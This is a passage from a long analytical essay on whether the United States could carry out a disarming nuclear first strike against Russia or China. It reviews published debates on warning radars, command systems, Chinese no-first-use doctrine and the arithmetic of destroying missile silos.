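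The evidence about submarines is better, and it supports Lieber and Press. Blair and Chen report that Russian missile submarines completed three patrols in 2005, of unknown length. Even if each lasted 78 days, as patrols typically did in the 1980s, and none overlapped, Russia had no missile submarine on patrol for 131 days that year. When one was on patrol, an attacker would still have had to find it.

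### The race to launch

According to Blair and Chen, both superpowers came to depend on launch on warning in the 1970s and 1980s, because neither trusted its silos and command posts to withstand a first strike. An ICBM's half-hour flight left a few minutes each to detect the attack, decide how to respond and launch. Submarine missiles could arrive in 15 minutes or less, but they were not accurate or powerful enough to destroy silos.

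From 1992 the United States deployed the Trident D-5, a submarine missile that could destroy hardened targets and reach them before Russia could launch its own missiles. Blair and Chen think Russia would have been unable to launch in time even if its radars and satellites had worked perfectly.

Lieber and Press had put more weight on the failings of the warning system, especially the gap in Russia's radar coverage towards the Pacific. Podvig called it "simply impossible" that an attack through the gap would take Russian leaders completely by surprise. Missiles from the Pacific could not reach every target a first strike would have to destroy, so other radars would detect the rest of the attack.

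In an online exchange he added that the gap was narrow, and that only missiles on carefully chosen paths could pass through it undetected. A missile aimed from the Pacific at the ICBM base at Dombarovsky, near Kazakhstan, would come into view of a radar outside Moscow about 12 minutes before impact. Russia could expect about as much warning of a missile fired from off the Norwegian coast.

Lieber and Press accepted that new information about one of the radars might make the gap in coverage smaller than they had thought, but they did not concede that it was small. They published maps of missile paths that avoided detection. Podvig could not reproduce them. He noticed that their map placed a northern radar too far north and gave it a field of view of less than 90 degrees, while his own data showed 110 degrees.

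They also answered that, whatever the size of the gap, submarines in the Pacific could attack targets in eastern Russia with only a few minutes' warning, while B-2 stealth bombers and stealthy cruise missiles attacked those in the west.

Using stealthy weapons to avoid Russia's radars would make the attack harder to keep secret, because those weapons travel on bombers, which take longer to prepare than the rest of the American force and are easier for Russian spies and satellites to notice. The bombers would also have to fly for hours, while the submarine missiles would take minutes, and the two would have to arrive at nearly the same time. If the bombers were late, the first nuclear explosions would alert the rest of Russia.

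Podvig's argument about warning time also helps Lieber and Press more than he may have intended. He wrote that detecting submarine launches would gain Russia very little because it would not give leaders much more time to assess an attack. That is a good reason to think the radar gap is unimportant, but it is also a reason to think Russia could not launch in time with or without the gap, as Lieber and Press assumed in their model. They also supported their case by citing his judgement that Russian leaders would hesitate to fire on a warning because they did not trust their own system.

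Blair and Chen accept the assumption too, but think an American leader would be foolhardy to act on it. They put the American margin at between a few seconds and a few minutes. Russia had built its command system around launch on warning and practised using it. The General Staff in Moscow, or one of several alternate command centres, could directly launch missiles from distant bases. An attack as large as the simulated one would involve so many launches from so many directions that even a decrepit warning system would probably raise the alarm early.

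The timing is so close that small changes could let Russia launch before American warheads arrived. Russian leaders who had already gone to their command posts during a crisis would decide faster than leaders woken at night, and some American missiles might launch late. The disarming strike would fail if even one regiment of silo-based missiles fired in time.

Russia's warning system has improved since then, though its radars have improved more than its satellites. It has built a network of new Voronezh radars, including one in the Irkutsk region of Siberia, and in 2017 the Russian military announced that its radars covered every approach to the country. By early 2015 the last of the old satellites had stopped working. Russia launched the first of a new type, called Tundra, that November and the sixth in November 2022, but by 2025 some appeared to have failed. Russia therefore probably still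 depends mainly on radar, as it did in 2006.

Warning radars are vulnerable to attack, as Ukrainian drones showed in May 2024 when they damaged the one at Armavir, in southern Russia. Even a complete network cannot give more warning than a missile's flight time. Russian leaders in 2026 are much less likely to be caught without any warning, but they would have about as little time to act on it as Blair and Chen described.

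### Cutting off the order to retaliate

Lieber and Press left Russian command posts off their target list, but Blair and Chen thought that attacking them was the only kind of first strike that could plausibly prevent Russia from retaliating. They wrote that such a "decapitation" strike might leave Russia with no usable weapons. Blair had earlier reported that the Soviet military ran secret computer simulations of this kind of attack, and that in the worst of them Soviet strategic forces were completely paralysed.

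Blair and Chen use this to argue that neither government could ever have carried out mutual assured destruction as a plan. Neither had real confidence that it could absorb a massive attack and then order retaliation, so both prepared to fire on warning or to strike first. Their claim that a completely disarming attack is not plausible holds only if decapitation fails, which is a large concession.

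The simulated attack might last several days, with bombers flying more than one mission. In the letters that Lantis and colleagues published, Wirtz suggested that intact command posts would give the Russians time to put together "a ragged retaliatory strike".

The Soviet Union prepared for an attack on its leaders by building Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and can send a launch order after the normal communication links have failed. Perimeter uses missiles that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They fly over the ICBM bases and broadcast launch codes directly to the silos for 20 to 50 minutes.

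A crew in a heavily protected bunker controls these command missiles. It can fire them only if the leadership has given permission in advance, the crew has lost all contact with the leadership, and sensors have detected nuclear explosions. Perimeter therefore needs a human decision to retaliate, though popular accounts often describe it as a "dead hand" that would act without one. As Podvig understood it, Soviet engineers had worked on a fully automatic system, but the military never deployed it.

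Perimeter makes decapitation much harder, because the attacker must destroy the bunker or the command missiles as well as kill the leaders and cut their telephone lines. But like Russia's submarines and mobile launchers, the system is more vulnerable in calm times. The leaders give their advance permission during a high alert, so an earlier attack might kill them before they had given it. Decapitation would be least likely to work in a crisis, after they had given permission.

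### What would survive

Blair and Chen therefore estimated that "between a handful and tens" of mobile weapons would survive, rather than the model's zero. They did not calculate this figure, but it is consistent with their other numbers. One to three regiments of mobile missiles would carry 9 to 27 warheads, and a submarine at sea would add about 56, the average for Russia's 12 missile submarines. The estimate depends on how well the United States could track launchers and submarines away from their bases. It would rise if some silos also survived, which Blair and Chen thought likely because they considered the model's figures for American accuracy optimistic.

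Russia would also keep the shorter-range weapons that the definition of primacy leaves out. Wirtz pointed out that it could fire hundreds of them at military bases, ports and transport hubs in Europe and Japan. Many of these targets are close to large cities, so millions of people in allied countries could die even if no warhead reached the United States.

A later estimate is much higher. *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* (Rodriguez, 2019), a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, concluded that between about 450 and 1,240 Russian warheads would survive. Rodriguez says her ranges are guesses. Her range for the share of submarine missiles that would survive is 10 to 100 percent, depending largely on how many submarines are on patrol.

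Rodriguez's figure for bombers is the hardest to accept. She expected 60 to 100 percent of their weapons to survive, or 280 to 470 warheads. But in 2006 Russia did not keep the bombers' warheads at the airfields, and Podvig wrote that neither Soviet nor Russian planners had ever assumed bombers had any chance of surviving. Without the bombers' weapons, her estimate falls to about 170 to 770 warheads, which is still far more than Blair and Chen expected.

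On 1 June 2025 Ukraine showed how exposed Russia's bombers were. Its security service had smuggled small drones into Russia, hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins, and had unsuspecting drivers truck the cabins to places near several air bases. The roofs opened by remote control, and the drones hit bombers at Olenya, in the Arctic, and at Belaya, in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had struck 41 aircraft. American officials thought the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten, some of them long-range bombers that can carry nuclear cruise missiles.

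Most of the bombers survived, and the drones did not hit Russia's silos, mobile launchers or submarines, so the attack was far from a disarming strike. But it suggests that surprise is possible even when tension between two countries is high. Russia had been at war with Ukraine for more than three years. After Ukrainian drones hit one of its main bomber bases in 2022, it moved aircraft to more distant airfields but still left them in the open.

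Ukraine's preparations also looked nothing like the ones Blair and Chen expected Russian intelligence to notice, such as arming bombers and sending submarines to sea. Radars built to detect ballistic missiles were no help against drones launched from a truck close to the runway.

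## Why Chinese strategists doubted that superiority could be used

Chinese strategists had a much weaker force to defend than their Russian counterparts, and they mostly argued about what the United States could do with its superiority rather than how many missiles would survive. Blair and Chen write that Chinese leaders did not believe anyone could convert nuclear superiority into real coercive power. In the same issue of *China Security*, the physicist Li Bin, who directed the arms control programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published *Paper Tiger with Whitened Teeth* (2006). The title refers to Mao Zedong's remark that the atomic bomb was a paper tiger.

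### Striking second

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances, a policy strategists call no first use. Chinese planners pair it with *houfa zhiren*, the principle of gaining the upper hand by letting the enemy strike first. China would absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate later, with a limited number of weapons, against soft targets such as cities. Since it did not plan to fire quickly, it did not try to build a force that could launch on warning.

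According to Blair and Chen, Mao thought that China was too large and too rugged for anyone to conquer, with or without nuclear weapons. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), by the American political scientists Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, gives the fullest account of what Chinese leaders expected from the bomb. It finds that Mao and his successor Deng Xiaoping wanted nuclear weapons to deter a nuclear attack and to stop stronger states from bullying China, and that neither saw them as a way to win a war. Mao told the journalist Edgar Snow that having a few was "just fine". Deng told Canada's prime minister in 1983 that anyone who tried to destroy China would "suffer some retaliation".

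Planners who think this way have little reason to want parity. They plan only to hit some cities after an attack, and the number of cities does not grow when the enemy builds more missiles. They would need more warheads to keep up only if they planned to destroy those missiles. For retaliation they need a few weapons that survive the attack, which they can get by hiding missiles better as well as by building more. In the mid-1980s the American and Soviet arsenals were each more than fifty times the size of China's, and Beijing made no attempt to catch up.

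Blair and Chen also note that American leaders considered using nuclear weapons against China during the Korean War in 1953, during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, and shortly before China's first nuclear test in 1964. They decided against it each time. Allies would have objected, information about China's nuclear sites was sketchy, and China could have rebuilt whatever the attack destroyed.

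These cases show that a country with overwhelming superiority may still not attack. They do not show that a small arsenal deters, because China had no nuclear weapons in any of them. Nor do they show that threats fail. Blair and Chen attribute American restraint partly to China's willingness to negotiate and compromise, which is also how a government might behave if the threats were working.

Li Bin took coercion more seriously in a different theory of nuclear stability, which he developed with Nie Hongyi, an officer in the Chinese army. *An Investigation of China–U.S. Strategic Stability* (Li and Nie 2009), published in Chinese in 2008 and translated the following year, starts from the nuclear taboo, the widely shared belief that nobody should use nuclear weapons. The taboo restrains a country that is able to carry out a disarming strike from doing so at will, but it does not prevent that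 country from making threats. Li and Nie therefore expect superiority to lead to nuclear coercion more often than to nuclear war, though war could still come through miscalculation or if the taboo weakened.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which published the translation, called an American first strike on China "inconceivable" in its summary, a stronger claim than Li and Nie make. NDU Press (2014), the publishing arm of the American National Defense University, reported that American political leaders thought a first strike next to impossible but that not all Chinese leaders agreed.

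### Choice or weakness?

China's arsenal could also have been small because of poverty and disorder, and its leaders could have later presented this as a wise choice. Fravel and Medeiros think both explanations are partly right. They give most weight to the beliefs of Mao and Deng, but add that the armed forces lacked the expertise and political freedom to develop a nuclear strategy until the mid-1980s.

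The history in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) supports the second explanation. Wu Riqiang, a political scientist at Renmin University in Beijing, describes how badly the Cultural Revolution disrupted the missile programme. In July 1967 the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, appointed General Xiang Shouzhi to lead the Second Artillery, the new missile force. He was denounced forty-three days later without having been told of the appointment. The factory that made a vital guidance component for the DF-5, the missile that could reach the United States, produced only seven of them between 1971 and 1977, but five in the first half of 1978, after the turmoil had ended.

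The period after the mid-1990s is a better test of why China kept its nuclear arsenal small, because the country was by then richer and its officers had more freedom to debate strategy. Fravel and Medeiros report that some officers discussed a doctrine for fighting a limited nuclear war, and that the leadership rejected it. China's conventional short- and medium-range missile force grew from a few hundred to perhaps 1,500, but estimates of its deployed nuclear warheads in 2009 ranged only from 121 to 160. If poverty had been the main reason for the small nuclear arsenal, the arsenal should have grown much faster.

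Fravel and Medeiros saw little evidence that China planned to exceed 500 warheads. China has since passed that number, so their explanation fits the decades before 2010 better than the years since.

Some Americans doubted that China's no-first-use pledge meant anything. In a paper written soon after China's December 2006 defence white paper, the National Institute for Public Policy, a research group in Virginia, argued that the wording committed China "to nothing". It cited press reports of Chinese plans for first use and a Chinese ambassador's statement that the pledge did not cover Taiwan. The Soviet Union had made a similar pledge in 1982 while planning for first use.

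Such doubts have a poor record, however. In May 1985 analysts at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China would move away from no first use, but BASIC, a London research group, notes that the policy was still central to Chinese strategy some 23 years later. Fravel and Medeiros found better evidence in Chinese military textbooks, including some meant only for officers. The textbooks describe only one kind of nuclear campaign for the Second Artillery, a counterstrike after an enemy has used nuclear weapons against China. China would have had little reason to train its own officers this way if it wanted only to mislead foreigners.

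### Secrecy in place of numbers

The doctrine works only if some weapons survive. Wu accepts that, by the methods American and Soviet analysts used during the Cold War, China had no ability to retaliate. He argues that China could still deter an attack because of "first strike uncertainty", a term coined by the political scientist Devin Hagerty in his work on India and Pakistan. Wu defines it as the probability that a country that strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation.

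To destroy every weapon, an attacker has to know how many exist and where they are. China keeps both secret. It stores mobile missiles in tunnels and plans to disperse them to hidden sites if it expects an attack. Launch crews stop and camouflage their vehicles when they learn that a satellite is about to pass overhead. An attacker that has located 20 missiles therefore cannot be sure that there is no twenty-first, and extra warheads will not help against a missile it does not know about. If one surviving missile could destroy a city, even a modest chance of missing one may deter the attack.

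Suppose China has 20 hidden missiles and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is only 36 percent. With five missiles it would be 77 percent, so having more missiles still helps a country that relies on secrecy. The assumption of independence favours the defender, because a spy or a new kind of satellite might reveal many hiding places at once.

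Washington and Moscow, by contrast, kept their own relations stable through openness. Their arms control treaties required them to exchange the coordinates of their missile sites and forbade concealment that would hinder verification. Wu writes that the United States sees uncertainty as a threat and builds more weapons to deal with it, whereas China relies on uncertainty so that it can build fewer.

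He faults Lieber and Press for assuming that American intelligence is perfect. The criticism is only partly fair, because their own argument about decoy silos relied on China being uncertain about what American sensors could detect. If neither side knows what the other can see, the outcome depends on which side worries more about being wrong.

### How much uncertainty is enough?

Wu thinks that doubt about the success of a first strike deters only above some threshold. He looks for that threshold by asking when American, Soviet and Chinese leaders began to believe that China could retaliate.

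In the late 1960s no Chinese strategists doubted that nuclear superiority could be used. China's bombers were unlikely to get through Soviet air defences, and its DF-2 missile took hours to fuel. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, said that the United States had no disarming capability against the Soviet Union but did have "some against China".

In 1974 American intelligence changed its assessment and concluded that China had a modest but credible ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union. By then China had deployed the DF-3, a mobile missile with a range of 2,650 kilometres. It had only about 25 of them, and each needed many support vehicles and four hours to prepare. Chinese leaders took another decade to agree with the American assessment, because until the mid-1980s most of their missile units could not launch without help from outside technicians. Foreign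 analysts who counted the missiles could not tell whether the crews were able to fire them, so they assumed the crews could.

Wu concludes from this that a country needs only missiles that can reach its enemy, some mobility and some concealment. The threshold is low, but China's force in 2006 did not clearly meet it against the American mainland. The DF-3 could not reach the United States, and the DF-5A, which could, sat in a fixed silo and depended on concealment alone. According to Wu's own table, China first deployed mobile ICBMs in 2007. His criterion does count American bases overseas, which China's shorter-range mobile missiles could reach. But Lieber and Press's narrower claim concerned weapons that could hit the United States itself, so the history of the DF-3 does not refute it.

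Wu also acknowledges that the mobile missiles were exposed. In peacetime they stayed in garrisons or in tunnels, where an attacker could trap them by collapsing the entrances. They could launch only from sites that crews had surveyed beforehand, and a launch unit for the medium-range DF-21 included six vehicles. Most warheads were stored at separate bases, so a surprise attack might leave no time to bring them to the missiles. Wu thinks such an attack unlikely but possible, and therefore calls China's retaliation uncertain rather than assured. Fravel and Medeiros prefer the term "assured retaliation" for the ability China sought but did not necessarily have.

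How much uncertainty deters an attacker also depends on what the attacker expects to happen if it does not strike. In calm times the alternative to a first strike is peace, and hardly any leader would risk a city for the chance to disarm China. In a severe crisis, leaders who believe China is about to fire may compare an imperfect first strike with a full Chinese attack, which makes the risk of missing a few missiles look smaller. Blair and Chen make a similar exception for Russia. They think American leaders might reasonably consider striking first if they believed a nuclear attack was imminent and unavoidable.

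Better intelligence would weaken the argument more gradually. When Li and Nie wrote, the Pentagon was planning a network of radar satellites that could follow moving vehicles through cloud, with the first launches due in 2008. They thought China could defeat the system cheaply, but neither Chinese nor American commanders would know whether it was still tracking China's missiles. The United States cancelled the programme in 2008 but kept trying to find mobile missiles by other means. In 2020 Wu tried to quantify the problem by modelling how many Chinese missiles would survive a first strike.

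Li and Nie worried most about misplaced American confidence. They wrote that some American scholars were certain a first strike could destroy all of China's long-range weapons. If they meant Lieber and Press, they left out the 2006 article's warnings about uncertainty. Li and Nie's point still matters, because hidden missiles deter an attack only if the attacker doubts that it has found them all.

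### Conventional weapons and missile defence

Blair and Chen argue that China worried less about American nuclear weapons than about accurate conventional ones. Cruise missiles and guided bombs might destroy Chinese missiles without breaking the nuclear taboo, so an American president might be more willing to use them. China could then lose its deterrent before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, and its no-first-use pledge would forbid it to retaliate with whatever nuclear weapons it had left.

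In 2006 Blair and Chen thought the United States was "on the verge" of being able to disarm China with conventional weapons. They probably overstated the danger. The attacker would still have to find every missile and hit it directly, so a conventional attack would probably leave more missiles intact than a nuclear one. But a president might be more willing to order a conventional attack, and in a war over Taiwan the United States would already be using the same weapons against other targets on the mainland.

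The possibility led to the most serious Chinese debate about no first use. Lieggi's *Going Beyond the Stir* reports that in July 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu told journalists China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States fired missiles and precision-guided munitions at Chinese territory. Many Chinese officers and strategists publicly disagreed with him. One contributor to the World Security Institute's *China Security* (2005) called nuclear pre-emption suicidal and not credible, and recommended keeping the no-first-use pledge and building much stronger conventional forces.

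China kept its no-first-use pledge but left some doubt about what would count as first use. Fravel and Medeiros cite Chinese sources that would allow a nuclear response to a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces, or to one with comparable effects, such as the destruction of the Three Gorges Dam. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) call this limited ambiguity, which China allowed while keeping its strategy of retaliation. The ambiguity may discourage attacks on Chinese missiles, but it also makes an accidental nuclear war more likely. American pilots bombing a base that houses both nuclear and conventional missiles might not realize they had crossed China's threshold for nuclear use.

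Chinese military strategists still had this concern in 2013. In a textbook from that year, quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, they considered what would happen if the United States used "prompt global strike" against China's nuclear forces. Prompt global strike was an American plan for conventional weapons that could hit targets anywhere in the world within about an hour.

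Missile defence troubled Chinese writers because, as Lieber and Press had argued, it would have to stop only the missiles that survived a first strike. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of a force of 20 missiles, the defence would have to stop two. If China doubled its force and the attack were equally effective, the defence would have to stop four. Li and Nie therefore thought that adding a few missiles would do little to overcome even a few interceptors, and they recommended cheap decoys instead. They doubted that the American system would work in a real war, but feared that it might still encourage American leaders to make threats.

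Missile defence also makes Chinese leaders unsure whether their retaliation would succeed, just as China's hidden missiles make an American president unsure whether a first strike would. Wu found no historical cases that could show how much doubt would be enough to deter an attack when both sides were unsure.

### What China still defends

Beijing repeated its unconditional pledge of no first use in its November 2025 arms control white paper, and said that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires. Chinese officials still treat nuclear danger as mainly political. Zhao (2024), a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, reports that they want China and the United States to stabilize their political relationship before taking up nuclear issues.

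The case for a small, hidden force that is slow to fire is harder to reconcile with what China has built. In 2013 Wu cited China as proof that stability was possible with few weapons at low readiness. In *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, Kaufman and Waidelich (2023) surveyed Chinese publications, mostly from 2017 to 2022, and found that new technology seemed to be changing how the writers understood deterrence and strategic stability.

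China's new silo fields are visible in commercial satellite images, so concealment cannot protect them as Wu described. China could leave many of the silos empty so that an attacker would not know which ones hold missiles. It could also launch on warning, giving up its old plan to absorb an attack before responding. Launching on warning of a nuclear attack need not break China's no-first-use pledge, and Fravel and Medeiros had already found support in Chinese sources for retaliating on credible warning alone. But China cannot reliably tell from radar and satellite data whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead, so the conventional weapons that worried Chinese writers in 2006 could now trigger a nuclear launch by mistake.

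## Could every missile silo be destroyed?

Since an attacker knows where a silo is, whether the missile inside survives depends on the power of the explosion, its distance from the silo and the silo's strength. Analysts outside government can estimate all three, and for decades they have combined them in one short formula.

### The arithmetic of a silo attack

Engineers describe a silo's hardness as the blast pressure that would destroy it, in pounds per square inch (psi). The lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which a given warhead produces that pressure. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) gives the example of an American Minuteman silo, which could withstand about 2,000 psi, so a half-megaton warhead would have had to explode within roughly 300 metres to destroy it.

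A warhead's lethal radius grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, so doubling the power lengthens the radius by about a quarter. Doubling the radius takes eight times the power, but an attacker can get the same benefit by halving the CEP. Hardening a silo shortens the radius by the same cube-root rule. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, points out that a missile of moderate accuracy and power may threaten a silo built for 300 psi but probably not one hardened to 2,000 psi.

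If warheads scatter randomly around the aim point, the chance that one of them destroys its silo is

1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

multiplied by reliability, which is the share of warheads that arrive and explode as intended. When the lethal radius equals the CEP, half of the working warheads destroy their targets, since half of them fall inside that circle by definition. When it is twice the CEP, 94 percent do.

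Bunn and Tsipis analysed the attack that most worried Washington at the time, a Soviet SS-19 strike on Minuteman silos. The SS-19's CEP was about 250 metres, so one working warhead had a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo, and two working warheads had an 86 percent chance. With a more plausible reliability of 75 percent, the chance for two warheads fell to 72 percent.

Suppose a modern warhead has a 97 percent chance of destroying a silo if it works, and 90 percent of warheads work. Each warhead then has an 87 percent chance of destroying its target. Two warheads aimed at each of 100 silos would destroy more than 98 on average, but the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 20 percent. That chance rises to 81 percent with three warheads per silo and 97 percent with four, provided that failures are independent.

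The last few silos take many warheads to destroy. In 2001 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group with its own nuclear analysts, simulated an attack on the 360 silos Russia then had. In NRDC's *Attacking Russia's Nuclear Forces*, 720 of the best American warheads severely damaged all but 24 silos. Another 360 warheads of a less accurate type destroyed only seven more. The calculation appears not to allow for missiles that fail.

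### How accurate are the warheads?

Lieber and Press reported that their simulated attack still succeeded when American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than expected. Blair and Chen thought this test was too narrow. They wrote that public estimates of missile accuracy varied by 30 percent or more and that Lieber and Press had chosen figures at the optimistic end. If the starting figure was too optimistic and accuracy then worsened by 20 percent in wartime, the real CEP (the median miss distance) might be 40 to 50 percent larger than the one in the model.

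The table below uses the formula to test the complaint, assuming 100 silos, a reliability of 90 percent and a lethal radius twice the expected CEP.

| Actual CEP | Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | Chance that no silo survives, three warheads each | Chance that no silo survives, four warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 94% | 68% | 94% |
| 20% larger | 85% | 29% | 75% |
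| 40% larger | 76% | 4% | 35% |
| 50% larger | 71% | Under 1% | 18% |

On these assumptions, Blair and Chen are right. An attack with four warheads per silo would probably still succeed if accuracy fell by 20 percent, but would probably fail if it fell by 50 percent.

But the result depends on how much more accurate the attacker's warheads are than they need to be. If the lethal radius were three times the expected CEP, a CEP 50 percent larger would still leave each working warhead a 94 percent chance of destroying its silo. Bunn and Tsipis likewise wrote in 1983 that an error of 10 or 20 percent makes little difference when a weapon is twice as accurate as it needs to be.

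Public figures from around 2006 do not suggest that American warheads had such a wide margin against the hardest Russian silos. NRDC gave a CEP of 91 metres for the MX, which the air force had since dismantled, and 129 to 183 metres for the Trident II submarine missile. The upper Trident figure is 42 percent larger than the lower, about the spread Blair and Chen described. The chance that one W88, the Trident's high-yield warhead, destroys the hardest type of Russian silo is 61 percent at the lower figure and 38 percent at the upper.

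Lieber and Press have since put the odds much higher. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their 2017 article, an American submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo has risen from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent now. They credit better missile guidance and better ways for a submarine to determine its position. They conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 silos. If the 90 percent already allows for failed missiles, two warheads per silo would leave two standing on average, and three would give an 82 percent chance of destroying them all.

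An attacker can test the accuracy of its own missiles but not the hardness of enemy silos. American planners calculated that severely damaging the hardest Russian silos would take pressures of 10,000 to 25,000 psi. When Bunn and Tsipis wrote, nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so engineers relied on theory and on tests of scale models with chemical explosives.

In 2006, Lieber and Press also tested the case in which Russian silos were 50 percent harder than expected. Under the cube-root rule, this shortens the lethal radius by only about 13 percent, which has the same effect as a CEP roughly 14 percent larger.

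The three problems they tested separately would weaken an attack more in combination. If the 100 silos in the table were 50 percent harder than expected, the CEP were 20 percent larger and only 70 percent of weapons worked, about ten silos would survive an attack with three warheads per silo, and four or five would survive an attack with four. An attacker who must destroy every silo has to consider this combination, even though a planner might reasonably judge it unlikely.

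### Errors that warheads share

All these calculations assume that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. With 2,000 independent warheads, good and bad luck nearly cancel out, so a planner can closely predict how many will succeed. Bunn and Tsipis argue that some errors affect many warheads at once and so would not cancel out across the attack.

Bias is the distance between the target and the average point of impact. If a map places one silo 20 metres south of its true position, it probably misplaces the neighbouring silos too. Missiles launched from the same area pass through the same part of the earth's gravity field, so any error in the gravity map shifts them all in the same direction. Warheads descending on one missile field also meet the same wind and rain. Heavy rain or snow can wear away a warhead's nose cone much faster than normal and throw the warhead off course.

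Bunn and Tsipis found that a shared error, or bias, of less than about 100 metres made almost no difference against a 2,000 psi silo, because the lethal radius was three times as large. Against harder silos, modern American submarine warheads may have a lethal radius of only about 100 metres, so by the same proportion a bias of 30 or 40 metres would begin to matter.

Peacetime tests reveal only some of these errors. In the early 1980s the United States tested a new ICBM 25 to 30 times in its first years and five to ten times a year after that. The missiles flew from California to Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll with some of the calmest air in the world. No test followed the path a missile would take to Russia, and a test along one path cannot measure gravity errors along another. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would have covered close to 10,000.

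Warheads of the same type may also share a fault. When the United States developed a new warhead for the Minuteman III, the first three nuclear tests yielded considerably less than predicted, and the designers had to change the design before a fourth test reached full power. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a hidden fault like this would make a type of warhead fail against silos, an attack that relies on that type has at most a 90 percent chance of complete success, however many warheads it uses.

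An attacker can reduce the danger by aiming different types of weapon at the same silo. It can also draw the warheads for each silo from different missiles, so that one failed launch does not leave a silo untouched.

Bunn and Tsipis estimated that unfavourable but plausible errors in accuracy, reliability, explosive power and silo hardness, together with some interference between warheads, would cut the share of silos destroyed in the Soviet attack from 72 percent to 45 percent. A large bias could reduce it to 31 percent. They concluded that the attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 percent of American ICBMs, and that no narrower estimate was realistic.

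That range applies to the Soviet missiles of 1983, and the authors did not expect it to last. They calculated that if the SS-19 became twice as accurate, two warheads per silo would destroy more than 80 percent of silos even with unfavourable errors. Better accuracy has therefore weakened their argument that an attack could not destroy most silos much more than their argument that it could not destroy all of them.

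### When warheads destroy each other

Warheads aimed at the same silo can also disable or destroy one another, a problem planners call fratricide. If two warheads arrive together, radiation from the first explosion can disable the second. If the second arrives a little later, it meets the fireball, violent winds and thousands of tons of debris. A warhead falling at six kilometres per second would probably not survive hitting a particle weighing a few grams. Particles large enough to destroy it can take 20 minutes to fall back to the ground.

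Waiting for the debris to settle gives the defender time. A missile climbs out of its silo much more slowly than a warhead falls, so the dust does it little damage. Bunn and Tsipis thought that surviving missiles could safely leave before a second wave could safely arrive. The attacker might try to trap them by exploding more warheads over the field at regular intervals, a tactic called pindown, but that would use more of its arsenal.

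Lieber and Press answered the objection in 2017. According to Ludvik's summary in *Article Review 88* (2017), they argue that about a quarter of American ICBM warheads in 1985, and nearly all submarine warheads, would have exploded too far from a hardened silo to destroy it. Such a miss was the worst outcome because it left the silo intact and filled the air with debris in the path of a second warhead. Modern warheads may fail to arrive, they argue, but those that arrive will destroy the silo. A second warhead is therefore needed only if the first fails in flight, in which case the first has raised no dust to block it.

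This is a good answer if modern warheads are as accurate as Lieber and Press believe, but it requires that almost none of them miss. In the worst case, the first explosion at each silo disables every warhead that follows, so only the first warhead that works can destroy the silo. If that warhead has a 97 percent chance of destroying its silo, three silos in every 100 survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 5 percent, even with ten warheads assigned to each. If it has a 99 percent chance, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 37 percent.

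Real interference would probably be less severe. Bunn and Tsipis assumed that an attacker who waited ten minutes would lose only 5 percent of second-wave warheads, though they expected the rest to be less accurate.

Dust from explosions at neighbouring silos adds to the problem. Silos in an American Minuteman field stood about eight kilometres apart, close enough for the clouds from separate explosions to merge within ten minutes and cover the whole field. An attacker would have to time its warheads so that nearly all those aimed at a field arrived before the dust from the first explosions spread.

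Missiles that fail at launch are easier to deal with. An ICBM's main rocket burns for only three to five minutes, so commanders would soon know about many of the failures and could assign the same targets to other missiles. If they can see nine out of ten failures in time, and the replacements are as reliable as the originals, effective reliability rises from 90 to about 98 percent. In the earlier example with two warheads per silo, the chance of destroying all 100 silos would rise from 20 percent to about 78 percent.

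However, the replacements would arrive several minutes late. They might have to pass through dust from strikes on neighbouring silos, and the delay would give the defender more time to launch the targeted missiles.

### A fuze that corrects for misses

The most important improvement since 2006 may be the new fuze on the W76 submarine warhead. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) describes how it works.

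A warhead can destroy a silo by exploding anywhere inside a dome-shaped space above it where the blast is strong enough. The old fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead coming in slightly too high would pass over the silo and explode beyond the dome.

The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude when it is 60 to 80 kilometres up, before the air has slowed it much. A warhead that is higher than planned will overshoot, so the fuze detonates it earlier, while it is still close enough to destroy the silo. The fuze cannot lengthen the flight of a warhead that is falling short, so planners aim slightly beyond the silo to turn most errors into overshoots. The fuze helps much less when a warhead drifts to one side, because changing the height of the explosion does not move it sideways.

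Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the new fuze raises a W76's chance of destroying a silo hardened to 10,000 psi from about one half to 86 percent. Three warheads with the old fuze would be needed to do as well. Against a 2,000 psi target, the chance rises from 83 to 99 percent. The navy received its first warheads with the new fuze in 2009. By 2017, Kristensen and colleagues thought that every warhead on American submarines could destroy hardened targets, compared with about 20 percent a decade earlier.

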